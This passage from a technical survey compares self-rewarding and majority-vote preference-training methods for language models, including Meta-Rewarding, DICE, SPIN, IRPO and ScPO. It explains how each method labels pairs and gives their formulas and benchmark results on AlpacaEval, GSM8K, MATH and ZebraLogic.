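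*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) also tries to improve the model's judging. Llama 3 8B Instruct wrote seven answers per prompt and graded each one 11 times. For the answer whose grades varied most, the same model compared the written judgements two at a time, in both orders, and decided which followed the grading rules better. The best and worst judgements became a preference pair. In the first two of four rounds, DPO trained the model on both answer pairs and judgement pairs.

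The method also controls length when choosing the pairs. The chosen answer is the shortest of those scoring near the top, and the rejected answer is the longest of those scoring near the bottom. A parameter, ρ, sets the width of both score ranges. With a best score of 4.8, a worst of 3.8 and ρ = 0.4, the chosen answer is the shortest one scoring at least 4.4, and the rejected answer is the longest one scoring at most 4.2.

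Four rounds of Meta-Rewarding raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 22.9% to 39.4%. Self-Rewarding with the same kind of length control reached 35.5%. It is unclear whether better judging produced the extra four points. When each final model picked the best and worst of seven answers, GPT-4 agreed with the two models' choices about equally often, in 64.5% and 64.4% of cases. On 170 pairs that GPT-4 had already labelled, the Meta-Rewarding model matched GPT-4's labels more often than the Self-Rewarding model did, 57.4% against 53.0%, but each figure has a standard error of about four points.

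Both methods suit chat, writing and advice, where a reader can judge most of an answer's quality by reading it. A five-point scale works less well once most answers are good, because many get the same score. *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) avoids the scale by showing the model two answers and asking which is better.

### Reusing the DPO score as a label

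A model trained with DPO already contains a scorer, the implicit reward, which measures how much more probable an answer has become since training began. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards*, used it to label new pairs and called the method DICE. The score is

score = β · log( latest(y | x) / previous(y | x) ) − α · |y|

where "latest" is the current policy and "previous" is the model it was trained from. |y| is the answer's length, which DICE counts in characters, and α is a penalty on length.

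In the first section's example, the implicit rewards were 1.0 for the 100-token answer and 0.5 for the 50-token answer. Without a length penalty, DICE would choose the longer answer. A penalty of 0.01 per token would make the scores equal, and any larger penalty would reverse the label. Chen and colleagues set the penalty, α, before training to make chosen and rejected answers equally long on average. For Zephyr 7B, this changed the average length difference from 1,031 characters to −21.

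Training ran for two rounds, with 16 answers sampled per prompt. Pairs from the original DPO dataset were mixed in to prevent forgetting, and an equal mixture worked best for Zephyr. The next table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

| Training | Zephyr 7B (%) | Llama 3 8B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting DPO model | 12.7 | 18.2 |
| Two more rounds of DPO on the old pairs | 5.0 | 21.0 |
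| Two rounds with the model as judge | 14.1 | 21.8 |
| Two rounds of DICE | 20.7 | 27.6 |

Chen and colleagues chose β for each method by its AlpacaEval 2 score, which probably inflates all the trained models' results somewhat. But DICE also did best on Arena-Hard, which a different model judged. Length control accounted for most of DICE's gain. In the first Zephyr round, the win rate was 13.3% with neither the length penalty nor the old pairs, 18.9% with the penalty alone and 19.0% with both.

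DICE trains a model using a score the model already contains. The original DPO training used answers written by other models, while DICE applies the preferences learned from them to text the policy itself writes. Chen and colleagues suggest that this difference is one of the main sources of the gain.

The labels matched GPT-4o's preferences on 69.8% of 500 pairs of Zephyr's answers. Every pair has the same weight at the start of a DPO round, so each wrong label roughly cancels a right one. If we treat GPT-4o's preferences as correct, 100 pairs give about as much useful signal as 40 correctly labelled ones. A separate reward model trained on the same data matched GPT-4o less often, at 62.4%.

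Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, found the opposite in a broader comparison with six language models. Separate reward models were usually more accurate on ordinary test pairs and on paraphrased or translated answers. The DPO score did as well or better on mathematics and code, which the training data had not focused on. It is weaker elsewhere because it depends on the exact tokens. Making one answer more probable does not always raise the score of a differently worded answer with the same meaning, and can even lower it. The results may conflict because DICE scores the policy's own answers, which use wording the policy tends to produce.

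DICE therefore suits general instruction following, with prompts like those in the original preference data. It needs no new labels, but it has to start from a well-trained DPO model, which itself required labelled data. Chen and colleagues saw no further improvement after three rounds.

### Confidence and likelihood as scores

The cheapest score comes from the probabilities that the model computes while writing. van Niekerk, Vukovic and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Training Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning from Self-Feedback*, rank solutions by the model's confidence in the final answer. The model starts ten solutions with its ten most probable first tokens and completes each one greedily. A program then finds the tokens that state the final answer and calculates

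confidence = average of (highest token probability − second-highest token probability)

A token contributes the difference between its top two probabilities to a solution's confidence, which is 0.85 if they are 0.9 and 0.05, but only 0.05 if they are 0.4 and 0.35. More confident solutions become the chosen ones in the preference pairs. The pairs can train the model directly with DPO or train a reward model for reinforcement learning with PPO.

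| Model and test | Before (%) | Trained with DPO (%) | Trained with PPO (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B, GSM8K | 53.7 | 50.7 | 58.6 |
| Gemma 2 2B, GSM8K | 85.6 | 84.7 | 88.1 |
| Phi-2, CommonsenseQA | 54.5 | 59.8 | 61.1 |

With DPO, the confidence labels improved results on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, but slightly worsened them on arithmetic. PPO improved all three results, so the labels do contain useful information. The difference may be due to PPO scoring new answers throughout training, while DPO uses a fixed set of pairs.

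The paper also gives an example of a confident mistake. Asked what people gain by thinking hard about a new subject, the model gave "fatigue" a probability of 99.3% and the correct answer, "knowledge", 0.4%. Training lowered the probability of "fatigue" to 71.2%, but the model's answer was still wrong.

*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) analyses an even simpler score, the answer's log-probability under the current policy. Its effect follows from the formula for the best policy in the first section. With the current policy π as the reference model and log π(y | x) as the reward, the result is

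opt(y | x) = π(y | x)^(1 + 1/β) / Z(x)

Suppose three answers have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. With β = 1, training changes these to 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. Training concentrates probability on the answer that was already most probable and never changes the order. Whether this helps or does harm depends on whether the most probable answer is usually right. Without division by length, the score also favours short answers.

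Another measure, self-certainty, is the average KL divergence between a uniform distribution over the vocabulary and the model's distribution for each next token. It is high when the model strongly favours a few tokens. As *Less Data Approximates More* (2026) points out, self-certainty does not depend on correctness, so training on it alone can reinforce confident errors. Some methods therefore combine confidence with known answers. *Confidence as a Reward* (2025) pairs correct with incorrect solutions and keeps the pairs with the largest difference in confidence, while *CAT* (2026) combines correctness, length and self-certainty. These methods may choose better pairs, but they require outside labels.

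Confidence may also become less reliable after each round. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) reports that a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters was well calibrated after SFT (its confidence matched how often it was right), but that DPO and reinforcement learning worsened its calibration. The DPO experiment used empty text as the rejected answer for two of its datasets, including GSM8K, so ordinary pairs might do less damage. Confidence works best on questions with short answers where the developer has already checked that confident answers are usually correct.

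### SPIN: the model's answers as the bad examples

Self-play fine-tuning (SPIN) needs no scorer because its labels are fixed in advance. *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2024) treats the answer in an SFT dataset as chosen and the policy's own answer to the same prompt as rejected. The loss has the same form as DPO's, with the previous round's model as the reference model.

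Four rounds of SPIN raised the average score of a version of Mistral 7B on six tests of knowledge and reasoning from 58.1 to 63.2. The model had already had SFT on the dataset that SPIN used, and more SFT on the full dataset gained less than a point. SPIN can therefore get more out of good example answers that a developer already has.

The method still needs the dataset's answers, which limit how far it can improve the model. Chen and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, training settles only when the policy's answers have the same distribution as the dataset's. They describe the dataset's answers as human, but the dialogues they used came from OpenAI models. Their experiment therefore shows a model learning to resemble a stronger one, with outside help coming from the answers rather than from labels.

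SPIN also did poorly in a later comparison. In *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.1 8B with several methods and measured length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2. The SFT model had 8.7%, SPIN reached 8.9% at best and Self-Rewarding reached 19.9%.

Chosen answers from another source can also cause problems if the policy assigns them low probability. Index SLM was first trained with human-written refusals as the chosen answers to unsafe requests, and it began to refuse too often and lost other abilities. Using a system prompt to make the model write the refusals itself avoided both problems.

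### When chosen and rejected answers become too similar

In Self-Rewarding, both answers in a pair come from the latest policy, so the rejected answers improve along with the chosen ones. Wang and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B this way for four rounds and scored the answers with GPT-4o-mini as a fixed outside judge. The score gap between chosen and rejected answers shrank to about a ninth of its original size, and the model's internal representations of the two became more alike. They attribute this to the fall in variety that often follows preference training.

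*Smaller Models, Better Rejects* (2026) shows why this weakens DPO in a simplified model, where each answer is a list of numerical features and training adjusts how much each feature counts. One update is

update = η · β · σ(−margin) · δ

η is the learning rate, and δ is the difference between the features of the chosen and rejected answers. At the start of every round the margin is zero and σ(−margin) is 0.5, however similar the answers are. The weight on each pair therefore gives no warning. If δ shrinks to a ninth, the update does too.

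Wang and colleagues derive a related limit for neural networks and conclude that the gradient vanishes as the representations converge. The limit includes a factor that can vary between pairs, so the conclusion follows only if that factor stays bounded. Common optimisers also rescale small gradients, so near-identical pairs may produce noisy updates rather than tiny ones.

SimPO could make the problem worse, because its target margin requires the model to score the preferred response clearly above the rejected one even when the two are nearly identical, and such pairs are prone to likelihood displacement.

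Sampling sixteen answers instead of four widens the expected gap between best and worst by a factor of 1.7, which makes up for only a small part of the ninefold loss. Wang and colleagues instead draw answers from two versions of the model. In each round, the current policy and the original SFT model each write seven answers, and the current policy scores them all. The chosen answer is the current policy's best, and the rejected answer is the lowest-scoring of all fourteen, which often comes from the older model. DPO on these pairs produces a temporary "future" model, which writes seven more answers. If the best of these scores higher than the current policy's best, it becomes the chosen answer. The current policy then trains on the improved pairs.

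| Training of Llama 3.1 8B | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled (%) | AlpacaEval 2, raw (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Self-Rewarding, four rounds | 19.9 | 19.7 |
| With rejected answers from the original model, four rounds | 25.7 | 29.1 |
| With the future model's chosen answers as well, two rounds | 27.9 | 29.4 |

Each round of the full method includes two training runs, so all three rows involve four runs. Most of the gain came from the older model's rejected answers, which are also the easier part to add. The benefit varied between models. The length-controlled win rate rose from 21.5% to 34.0% for Qwen2.5 7B, but only from 35.6% to 38.7% for Llama 3.1 70B, and it hardly changed for a 3B Llama model. A drawback of using old answers as bad examples is that they may contain mistakes the current policy no longer makes.

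*DRIFT* (2025) takes its rejected answers from real conversations in which users were dissatisfied and samples the chosen ones from the current policy. This keeps the chosen and rejected answers distinct in every round, but the users' dissatisfaction is again an outside signal.

### Why mathematics is harder to judge than style

A judge can assess relevance, clarity and organisation by reading an answer, but a mathematical solution can have all three and still contain a wrong number. To find the error, the judge has to redo the calculation, and a model that made a mistake while solving a problem may well repeat it while checking. Averaging several grades does not remove a mistake the model makes every time.

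The results fit this account. Self-Rewarding did not improve the win rate on mathematics and logic prompts in AlpacaEval 2, and its GSM8K score fell by 2.6 points. Meta-Rewarding improved only slightly on mathematics. But the training prompts in both experiments contained little mathematics, so neither experiment isolates the effect of the difficulty of judging. Yuan and colleagues attribute the Self-Rewarding result to this shortage of mathematics prompts.

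Checking an answer can be easier than producing one. Razin and colleagues trained a one-billion-parameter model to recognise Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes that visit every point of a network once and return to the start. Its DPO score identified the valid route in 99.3% of test pairs, although the model could not produce a single valid route. But every training label in that experiment was correct, which isn't guaranteed when a model labels its own data.

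One response is to make the judge's task smaller. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) has the model judge individual steps of a solution rather than the whole. Another is to train the model to check its own solutions. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) found that models trained this way solved problems about as well as models trained to solve them, and sometimes better, with shorter reasoning.

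When problems have a short final answer, ScPO can use a simpler approach. It counts how many sampled solutions reach each answer, so no model has to read the solutions. The count does not measure whether the reasoning is sound, and *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) warns that a correct answer can follow from flawed logic or lucky errors. For proofs, which have no final answer to count, its developers trained a separate verifier.

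## Labelling pairs by majority vote: self-consistency preference optimisation

ScPO takes its majority vote from self-consistency, a way of answering questions with an already trained model, and its loss from iterative reasoning preference optimisation (IRPO), which needs known answers.

### From voting at test time to training on the votes

*Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022) introduced the vote. The model solves a problem several times at a temperature above zero, and the most frequent final answer is chosen. This helps because a problem usually has one right answer and many possible wrong ones. If a model solves a problem only 40% of the time but its mistakes are scattered over many different answers, the right answer will still usually win the vote. But every question takes several times as much computation. As future work, the paper proposed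 training a model on the voted solutions so that a single attempt would be enough.

*Large Language Models Can Self-Improve* (Huang, Gu and colleagues, 2022) used majority voting to train PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters. In one example, a family orders a $10 appetiser and four $20 main courses and tips 20%. Two of three solutions give a total of $108, while the third omits the appetiser and gives $96. The method, LMSI (language model self-improved), keeps the two solutions that agree and trains the model on them with ordinary supervised fine-tuning.

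Using 32 solutions per training question and no known answers, LMSI raised PaLM's GSM8K accuracy with test-time voting from 74.4% to 82.1%. Across the tasks tested, a single attempt by the trained model did about as well as a vote by the original model, and sometimes better. Huang and colleagues also found that vote share was a good guide to correctness, since wrong majorities tended to be narrow. But LMSI keeps majority solutions however narrow the majority, and discards the minority solutions.

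### IRPO: learning from wrong solutions

Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, paired wrong solutions with correct ones. For GSM8K, Llama 2 70B Chat generated 30 solutions to each training problem, which gave up to ten pairs per problem and 55,000 to 60,000 pairs per round. They added a human-written solution to the correct set for each problem, so that hard problems also had a correct solution to pair with the wrong ones.

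Each round starts from the previous round's model, which also serves as the reference model. The loss adds an SFT term to DPO:

loss = −log σ( DPO margin ) − (α / |y⁺|) · log π(y⁺ | x)

The factor α sets the strength of the SFT term, and Pang and colleagues used α = 1 throughout. The table gives test accuracy in per cent. The three methods in the middle rows start from the same model and use the same solutions.

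| Training of Llama 2 70B Chat | GSM8K | MATH | ARC-Challenge (science questions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6 | 12.5 | 77.8 |
| SFT on the chosen solutions | 65.2 | 16.8 | 79.8 |
| DPO without the SFT term | 61.8 | 12.4 | 82.8 |
| IRPO, one round | 73.1 | 17.7 | 84.8 |
| IRPO, last round | 81.6 | 20.8 | 86.7 |

The last round was the fourth for GSM8K and the third for the other two. On GSM8K the gains shrank from 17.5 points in the first round to 0.5 in the fourth. New solutions from an updated model helped more than extra pairs from the old one. Doubling the number of pairs in the first round gave 74.8%, while a second round gave 78.0%.

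Neither part of the loss did as well alone as the two did together. With SFT alone, the rejected solutions became more probable along with the chosen ones. With DPO alone on GSM8K, the chosen solutions became less probable. *Surgical Post-Training* (2026) reports a similar pattern in later DPO training, where the chosen answers' implicit reward stopped growing and the rejected answers' fell sharply. This is a problem in mathematics, because a solution has to be right and making one wrong solution less probable leaves many others. It may be acceptable for an essay, which only has to be better than another essay.

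The SFT term starts weaker than the DPO term but does not fade. For a 100-token solution with α = 1, it pushes up the log-probability of each token in the chosen solution with a strength of 0.01. The DPO term's push with β = 0.1 is 0.05 at the start of a round and drops below 0.01 once the margin passes 2.2. After that, the SFT term provides most of the upward push on the chosen solution.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives another reason for the term, which is that DPO may fail to teach the model to produce a chosen answer that is too unlike its own writing. That explanation fits IRPO poorly, because the model wrote almost all the chosen solutions itself. The guide also explains how to get this kind of loss in the TRL library, by listing two loss types, "sigmoid" for DPO and "sft", each with a weight of 1.

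### ScPO step by step

ScPO replaces IRPO's known answers with votes. Prasad and colleagues used these steps for mathematics:

1. Start with a set of problems without answers. Show a language model four of them and ask it to write a similar one, and repeat this to enlarge the set.
2. Sample k solutions to each problem from the current policy. They used k = 8 and a temperature of 0.7.
3. Extract the final answer from each solution and count the votes for each answer.
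4. Drop the problem if the leading answer has fewer than τ votes.
5. Take a solution with the most common answer as chosen and one with the least common answer as rejected. If several solutions share that answer, pick one at random.
6. Give the pair a weight equal to the difference in votes divided by k.
7. Train the policy on the weighted pairs.
8. Repeat with the new model as both policy and reference model.

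The next table applies the first round's threshold, τ = 4, to eight solutions.

| Votes for each answer | Result | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| 7, 1 | Pair | (7 − 1)/8 = 0.75 |
| 5, 2, 1 | Pair; the answer with two votes goes unused | (5 − 1)/8 = 0.50 |
| 4, 4 | Passes the threshold, but the pair has no effect | 0 |
| 3, 3, 2 | Dropped | None |
| 8 | No rejected solution yet | Depends on further samples |

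When all eight solutions reach the same answer, none can serve as the rejected solution in a pair. This happens more often as training makes the model more consistent. Prasad and colleagues therefore sampled eight more solutions at a temperature of 1.2, which produces more varied answers, and looked for a rejected solution among them.

They also raised the threshold in the second round, to 0.7k for GSM8K and 0.6k for MATH. With eight samples, the most common answer then needs at least six votes on GSM8K and five on MATH. A problem whose votes split 5, 2, 1 would therefore still count in the second round on MATH but not on GSM8K.

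The threshold also filters out most invented problems that lack necessary information or make no sense, because solutions to them rarely agree. The model that writes a problem therefore doesn't have to supply its answer.

The ScPO experiments did use some outside help. The policy was the base version of Llama 3 8B, which has had no instruction tuning, but Llama 3 8B Instruct generated the new mathematics problems. Prasad and colleagues also held out about 800 labelled problems from each dataset and used them to choose the threshold and the best checkpoint. A developer with no labelled problems would have to make both choices some other way.

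### The weighted loss

For a pair with weight w, the ScPO loss is

loss = w · [ −log σ( DPO margin ) − (α / |y⁺|) · log π(y⁺ | x) ]

where w = (votes for the chosen answer − votes for the rejected answer) / k

The expression in square brackets is the IRPO loss. The weight multiplies both parts, so lowering w from 1 to 0.5 halves the pair's gradient without changing its direction.

Prasad and colleagues set β to 0.5 and α to 1. With these values, the worked pair from the first section has a DPO margin of 0.5 × (10 − 5) = 2.5, which contributes 0.08 to the loss. The chosen answer's average log-probability is −0.80, so the SFT term contributes 0.80. The total is 0.88. If the votes split 5, 2, 1, the pair's weight is 0.5, which reduces the loss to 0.44.

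If every problem has a known answer, the developer can pair correct solutions with incorrect ones and set every weight to 1, which turns ScPO into IRPO. The developer can also train on a mix of these pairs and pairs labelled by vote. In this semi-supervised version, the known-answer pairs keep a weight of 1 and the rest get their weight from the vote.

### Results on mathematics

Prasad and colleagues ran two rounds of each method on Llama 3 8B. They compared ScPO with LMSI, IRPO using known answers, and a version of IRPO in which a separate reward model, ArmoRM, chose the best and worst solutions. The table gives test accuracy in per cent, first for a single answer and then for a vote over eight answers.

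| Training of Llama 3 8B base | GSM8K, single | GSM8K, vote | MATH, single | MATH, vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.2 | 51.8 | 14.5 | 18.2 |
| IRPO with a reward model | 50.1 | 61.3 | 18.1 | 22.6 |
| LMSI | 56.7 | 62.6 | 17.0 | 20.2 |
| ScPO | 63.9 | 71.1 | 19.7 | 24.6 |
| IRPO with known answers | 64.3 | 72.6 | 20.3 | 26.9 |
| ScPO, semi-supervised | 66.6 | 74.8 | 20.5 | 26.9 |

The gain over the starting model on GSM8K is 22.7 points, with 19.9 from the first round and 2.9 from the second, although it is attributed to a single round in one passage of the paper. Part of the gain probably has little to do with arithmetic. A base model often rambles or leaves its answer in the wrong format, and any training on finished solutions tends to correct that. The starting model's majority-vote score is also uncertain, since the paper gives it as 51.8% in one place and 58.8% in another. Differences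 between trained models are therefore more informative than gains over the starting model.

When the models gave a single answer, training on voted labels worked about as well as training on known answers. The gaps were 0.4 points on GSM8K and 0.6 on MATH, both smaller than the standard error of the difference (about 1.9 and 0.8 points). Under eight-way voting, training on known answers did better by 1.4 points on GSM8K and 2.3 on MATH. Prasad and colleagues describe both of these gaps as under two points, but the MATH gap is larger than that and is unlikely to be due to chance.

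LMSI uses the same kind of vote as ScPO but trains only on the majority solutions. ScPO scores 7.2 points higher on GSM8K and 2.8 points higher on MATH, which suggests that the rejected solutions and the weights provide useful information.

The reward model had an advantage over the vote because its developers had trained it on the GSM8K and MATH training sets. Even so, Prasad and colleagues found that it ranked an incorrect solution above a correct one more often than the vote did. The vote produced more ties, but a tie has zero weight and so does no harm.

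The semi-supervised version beat IRPO by 2.4 points on GSM8K, but it also had up to 4,500 extra pairs from invented problems. The result therefore mainly supports adding problems labelled by majority vote to a set with known answers. It does not suggest that votes make better labels than known answers.

#### The repeat with Llama 3.1

The same experiment with Llama 3.1 8B gave similar overall results, with some important differences. On GSM8K, ScPO reached 64.2% with single answers, against 65.5% for training with known answers. Under eight-way voting the gap grew to 4.5 points, 75.1% against 79.6%, which is the clearest sign in the paper that voted labels reduce accuracy. On MATH, ScPO was slightly ahead with single answers, 23.2% to 22.9%, and 2.2 points behind under voting.

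The reward model did much better this time, reaching 60.0% on GSM8K. It trailed ScPO by four points, compared with almost fourteen with Llama 3. LMSI fell behind the reward model, at 52.4%. ScPO led the other methods that need no known answers in both experiments, but the size of its lead depended heavily on the starting model.

### Results on logic puzzles

ZebraLogic contains 1,000 logic puzzles in which a solver uses clues to work out who lives in which house, what they drink and so on. The answer is a complete table, and two solutions agree only if every cell matches. Because agreement is rare, Prasad and colleagues sampled 16 solutions per puzzle and accepted two matching tables as a majority in the first round, then required eight in the second.

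The starting model, Llama 3 8B Instruct, solved 11.6% of the puzzles. ScPO raised this to 17.0% after one round and 18.1% after two. LMSI reached 16.8%. One round with the reward model, ArmoRM, gave 11.3%, perhaps because ArmoRM had not been trained on such puzzles. Nearly all of ScPO's gain came from easy puzzles, where accuracy rose from 40.0% to 58.2%. On hard ones it rose from 0.4% to 2.5%.

Prasad and colleagues point out that the trained model outperformed the much larger Llama 3 70B Instruct, which solved 17.2%. With 1,000 puzzles, the standard error of each score is about 1.2 points, so this lead could be due to chance. The comparison is also uneven because ZebraLogic has no training set, and ScPO trained the model on the unlabelled test puzzles and rephrased copies of them. The gain therefore shows how much a model can improve on a fixed set of problems without being told the answers,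 but is weaker evidence of how it would do on puzzles it has never seen.

### How many votes are enough

ScPO depends on popular answers being right more often than unpopular ones. Prasad and colleagues measured this with Somers' D, a rank correlation that is 1 if correct solutions always have more votes than incorrect ones and 0 if votes and correctness are unrelated. It was 0.80 on GSM8K, 0.68 on MATH and 0.92 on ZebraLogic. The correlation was lowest on MATH, where training with known answers also kept a clear lead under majority voting.

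More samples make the vote more reliable. On GSM8K, the correlation was 0.39 with two solutions, 0.65 with four, 0.80 with eight and 0.89 with sixteen. Prasad and colleagues chose eight for mathematics to save computation and relied on the threshold and the weights to limit the effect of the remaining errors.

"Self-Consistency Preference Optimization" tested four thresholds in the first round on MATH. Pair quality is the accuracy of the chosen solutions minus that of the rejected ones, calculated afterwards from the known answers.

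| Threshold τ | Votes needed out of 8 | Pairs | Quality of the pairs (points) | MATH accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1k | 1 | 6,700 | 18 | 15.4 |
| 0.3k | 3 | 2,400 | 44 | 16.3 |
| 0.5k | 4 | 1,800 | 57 | 17.4 |
| 0.7k | 6 | 700 | 68 | 14.8 |

Multiplying the number of pairs by their quality gives a rough count of the useful labels left after right and wrong ones cancel: about 1,200, 1,060, 1,030 and 480 for the four thresholds. The first three thresholds keep nearly the same number of useful labels, yet accuracy rises by two points as the noise falls, so wrong labels apparently do more damage than cancelling right ones. At the strictest threshold, the number of useful labels drops by about half and most of the improvement disappears.

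A threshold of half the votes is a sensible starting point, but the best value depends on how hard the problems are. On MATH, few problems have an answer with a clear majority, so voting produced only about 600 pairs from the original training problems in the first round. Known answers produced 2,700, because a known answer can identify a correct solution even when most solutions are wrong. Pairs from invented problems made up for part of the difference.

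Weighting pairs by their vote margin helped less than filtering them. Without weights, single-answer accuracy after the first round was 2.5 points lower on GSM8K and 1.4 lower on MATH. After the second round, the differences were 1.3 and 1.0. Under eight-way voting on MATH, however, the unweighted version scored 25.6% after two rounds and the weighted one 24.6%, which contradicts Prasad and colleagues' statement that the weighted loss did better in all cases. The weights need no extra compute, so they are still worth using.

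### Why further rounds stop helping

A third round of ScPO raised accuracy only from 63.9% to 64.2% on GSM8K and from 19.72% to 19.76% on MATH. With eight-way voting, accuracy on GSM8K was highest after the first round, at 71.5%, and fell to 71.1% after the second and 70.8% after the third.

Prasad and colleagues suggest that training teaches the model to give the majority answer in a single attempt. This would explain why the second round improved single answers but not the vote. It does not fully explain the first round, which raised the accuracy of the vote itself by at least 12 points. It also does not explain why the third round failed to close the remaining seven-point gap between single answers and the vote on GSM8K.

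A shortage of new problems may be part of the reason. Jiao, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Optimization for Reasoning with Pseudo Feedback*, also trained models on voted mathematics answers with DPO, after a first stage that used answers from GPT-4o. They gave Llama 3.1 8B a different part of a collection of 790,000 problems in each round, and its MATH score rose in each of five rounds, from 55.0% to 57.8%. Mathstral 7B, which saw the same problems in every round, rose from 66.7% to 68.6% in two rounds and then slipped to 68.2% in the third. New problems seem to help more than a third pass over old ones, though the gains per round were small and the two runs differed in other ways too.

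Prasad and colleagues also tried a third round of training on the test questions, again without their answers. Scores rose to 65.4% on GSM8K and 20.0% on MATH. The extra gain is within sampling error, and using test questions makes the scores a poorer guide to performance on other problems.

### What ScPO leaves untested

Comparing ScPO with IRPO mainly shows the effect of the label source, though ScPO also weights its pairs and adds invented problems. The experiments don't test whether voted labels work with a preference loss that has no reference model.

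Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Improvement of Language Models by Post-Training on Multi-Agent Debate*, kept the labels fixed and varied the training method. Three copies of a model solve a problem, read each other's solutions and answer again. Solutions that match the final majority count as good and the rest as bad. Samanta and colleagues regard ScPO as a special case of their method without debate, although their losses lack ScPO's weights and SFT term.

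Samanta and colleagues trained four small models on three mathematics datasets with SFT, DPO, KTO (a preference loss that does not need pairs) and GRPO (a reinforcement learning algorithm). DPO beat SFT in eleven of the twelve combinations of model and dataset, though once by only 0.02 points. The largest model, Llama 8B, started at 57.9% on GSM8K for single answers. It fell to 42.1% with SFT and rose to 62.5% with GRPO, 72.4% with KTO and 77.4% with DPO. A limit of 256 tokens per answer lowered the starting scores, so some of these gains may come from learning to write shorter answers, but they report that improvements remained without the limit.

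These results support ScPO's use of rejected solutions. They also make the case for the SFT term less certain, because DPO did well here without it. In the IRPO experiments on GSM8K and MATH, however, plain DPO did worse than SFT. The experiments differ in model size, fine-tuning method and prompts, so it is unclear why the results disagree. None of the four methods is a preference loss without a reference model.

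No published work seems to test SimPO on majority-vote pairs. The closest is *Improving Large Vision and Language Models* (2025), in which a panel of models that process images and text score each other's answers. The highest- and lowest-scoring answers form the pairs, and the whole panel trains on them with SimPO. Because these labels come from peer grades, they share the weaknesses of judging more than those of voting. The SAO method from the first section also trains with SimPO, but on labels from a model judging its own answers.

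Combining SimPO and ScPO would be simple, since the vote weight can multiply the SimPO loss just as it multiplies DPO's. However, Meng and colleagues found that SimPO did better on GSM8K with an added SFT term, so a combined method should probably keep the one in ScPO. SimPO also uses the same target margin, γ, for every pair, even when the vote was close. Making γ proportional to the vote margin might help, but this is also untested.

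### Voting on programs and workflows

Counting answers works only if software can check whether two answers are the same. Two correct programs may share hardly a line of code, so Jiao and colleagues compare their outputs instead. For each programming problem, they collect about ten test inputs, run every sampled program on them and take the most common output for each input as the expected one. If three of five programs return 12 for some input and the others return 10 and 15, the expected output is 12.

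Each program's score is the share of tests on which it gives the expected output. A chosen program has to pass enough tests, and clearly more than the rejected one. Requiring it to pass every test would leave many problems without a chosen program, because some of the expected outputs, which are picked by majority vote, are wrong.

Jiao and colleagues applied this to DeepSeek-Coder 7B v1.5, which had first been trained on programs written by GPT-4o. Over three rounds, each adding problems, accuracy rose from 15.4% to 19.1% on APPS, a benchmark of programming problems, and from 22.9% to 24.3% on LiveCodeBench. The better-known LiveCodeBench result of 24.6% comes from a run that used GPT-4o labels in its first round. Even without those labels, the method relies on outside models, since GPT-4o and Mistral Large wrote the test inputs.

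Training on voted tests gave 17.4% accuracy after one round, compared with 16.9% for training on the tests supplied with APPS, although only 63% of the voted outputs were right. The number of tests seems to explain this. APPS supplied about five tests per problem on average, while the voted sets had about ten, enough for unreliable tests to separate good programs from bad ones together. When Jiao and colleagues cut the voted tests to the number supplied with APPS, accuracy fell to 14.8%, below that of the model they had started with.

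*RobustFlow* (2025) applies ScPO to agent workflows, which are plans that divide a task into steps carried out by language models or tools. A program converts each sampled workflow into a standardised graph, and workflows with identical graphs count as votes for the same plan. Votes are counted together across several phrasings of one request, and the winning workflow becomes the chosen answer for all of them. This teaches the model to plan the same way however the user words the request.

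### Voting on open-ended answers

Translations and summaries almost never match exactly, so voting on them requires measuring similarity. *Semantic Voting* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used a small embedding model, which turns each text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. An answer's score is its average similarity to the other answers. Suppose translations A and B have a similarity of 0.9, A and C 0.8, and B and C 0.6. The averages are 0.85 for A, 0.75 for B and 0.70 for C, so A becomes the chosen answer and C the rejected one.

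The implementation sampled 64 answers per prompt, grouped them by similarity and kept only the largest group. This removes answers that miss the task altogether, which would otherwise distort the averages. Both answers in a pair come from the largest group, and training uses plain DPO.

Semantic voting was compared with two other ways of labelling pairs, one in which the model graded its own answers and one that used its confidence. For Qwen 2.5 7B translating from German to English, semantic voting raised the BLEU score, which measures overlap with a reference translation, from 16.4 to 20.2. Grading gave 18.3 and confidence 7.3. With Llama 3 8B, voting raised the score only from 20.2 to 20.8, while training on confidence reduced it to zero. Confidence sometimes did best, for example with Llama 3.2 3B, but voting was the only one of the three that never failed badly. It also took between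 0.1% and 5% of the time the other two needed to build the pairs.

To check that the votes were informative, Jiang and colleagues swapped the chosen and rejected answers and trained again, which nearly always made the model worse than the starting model. The method's main drawback was a loss of variety. For Qwen 2.5 7B, the spread in meaning among German translations shrank by a fifth, as one might expect from a method that rewards the most typical answer.

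Typical answers are a reasonable target in translation, where good translations of a sentence resemble each other. For general instructions, the evidence on embeddings is mixed. Jiang and colleagues report some improvement on AlpacaEval. But Wu, Fernandes and colleagues (2024), in *Better Instruction-Following Through Minimum Bayes Risk*, used several measures of agreement to pick one of 30 sampled answers, without any training. Averaged over five Llama models, choosing by embedding similarity lowered the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 by 1.4 points compared with greedy decoding, while choosing by word overlap raised it by 1.3.

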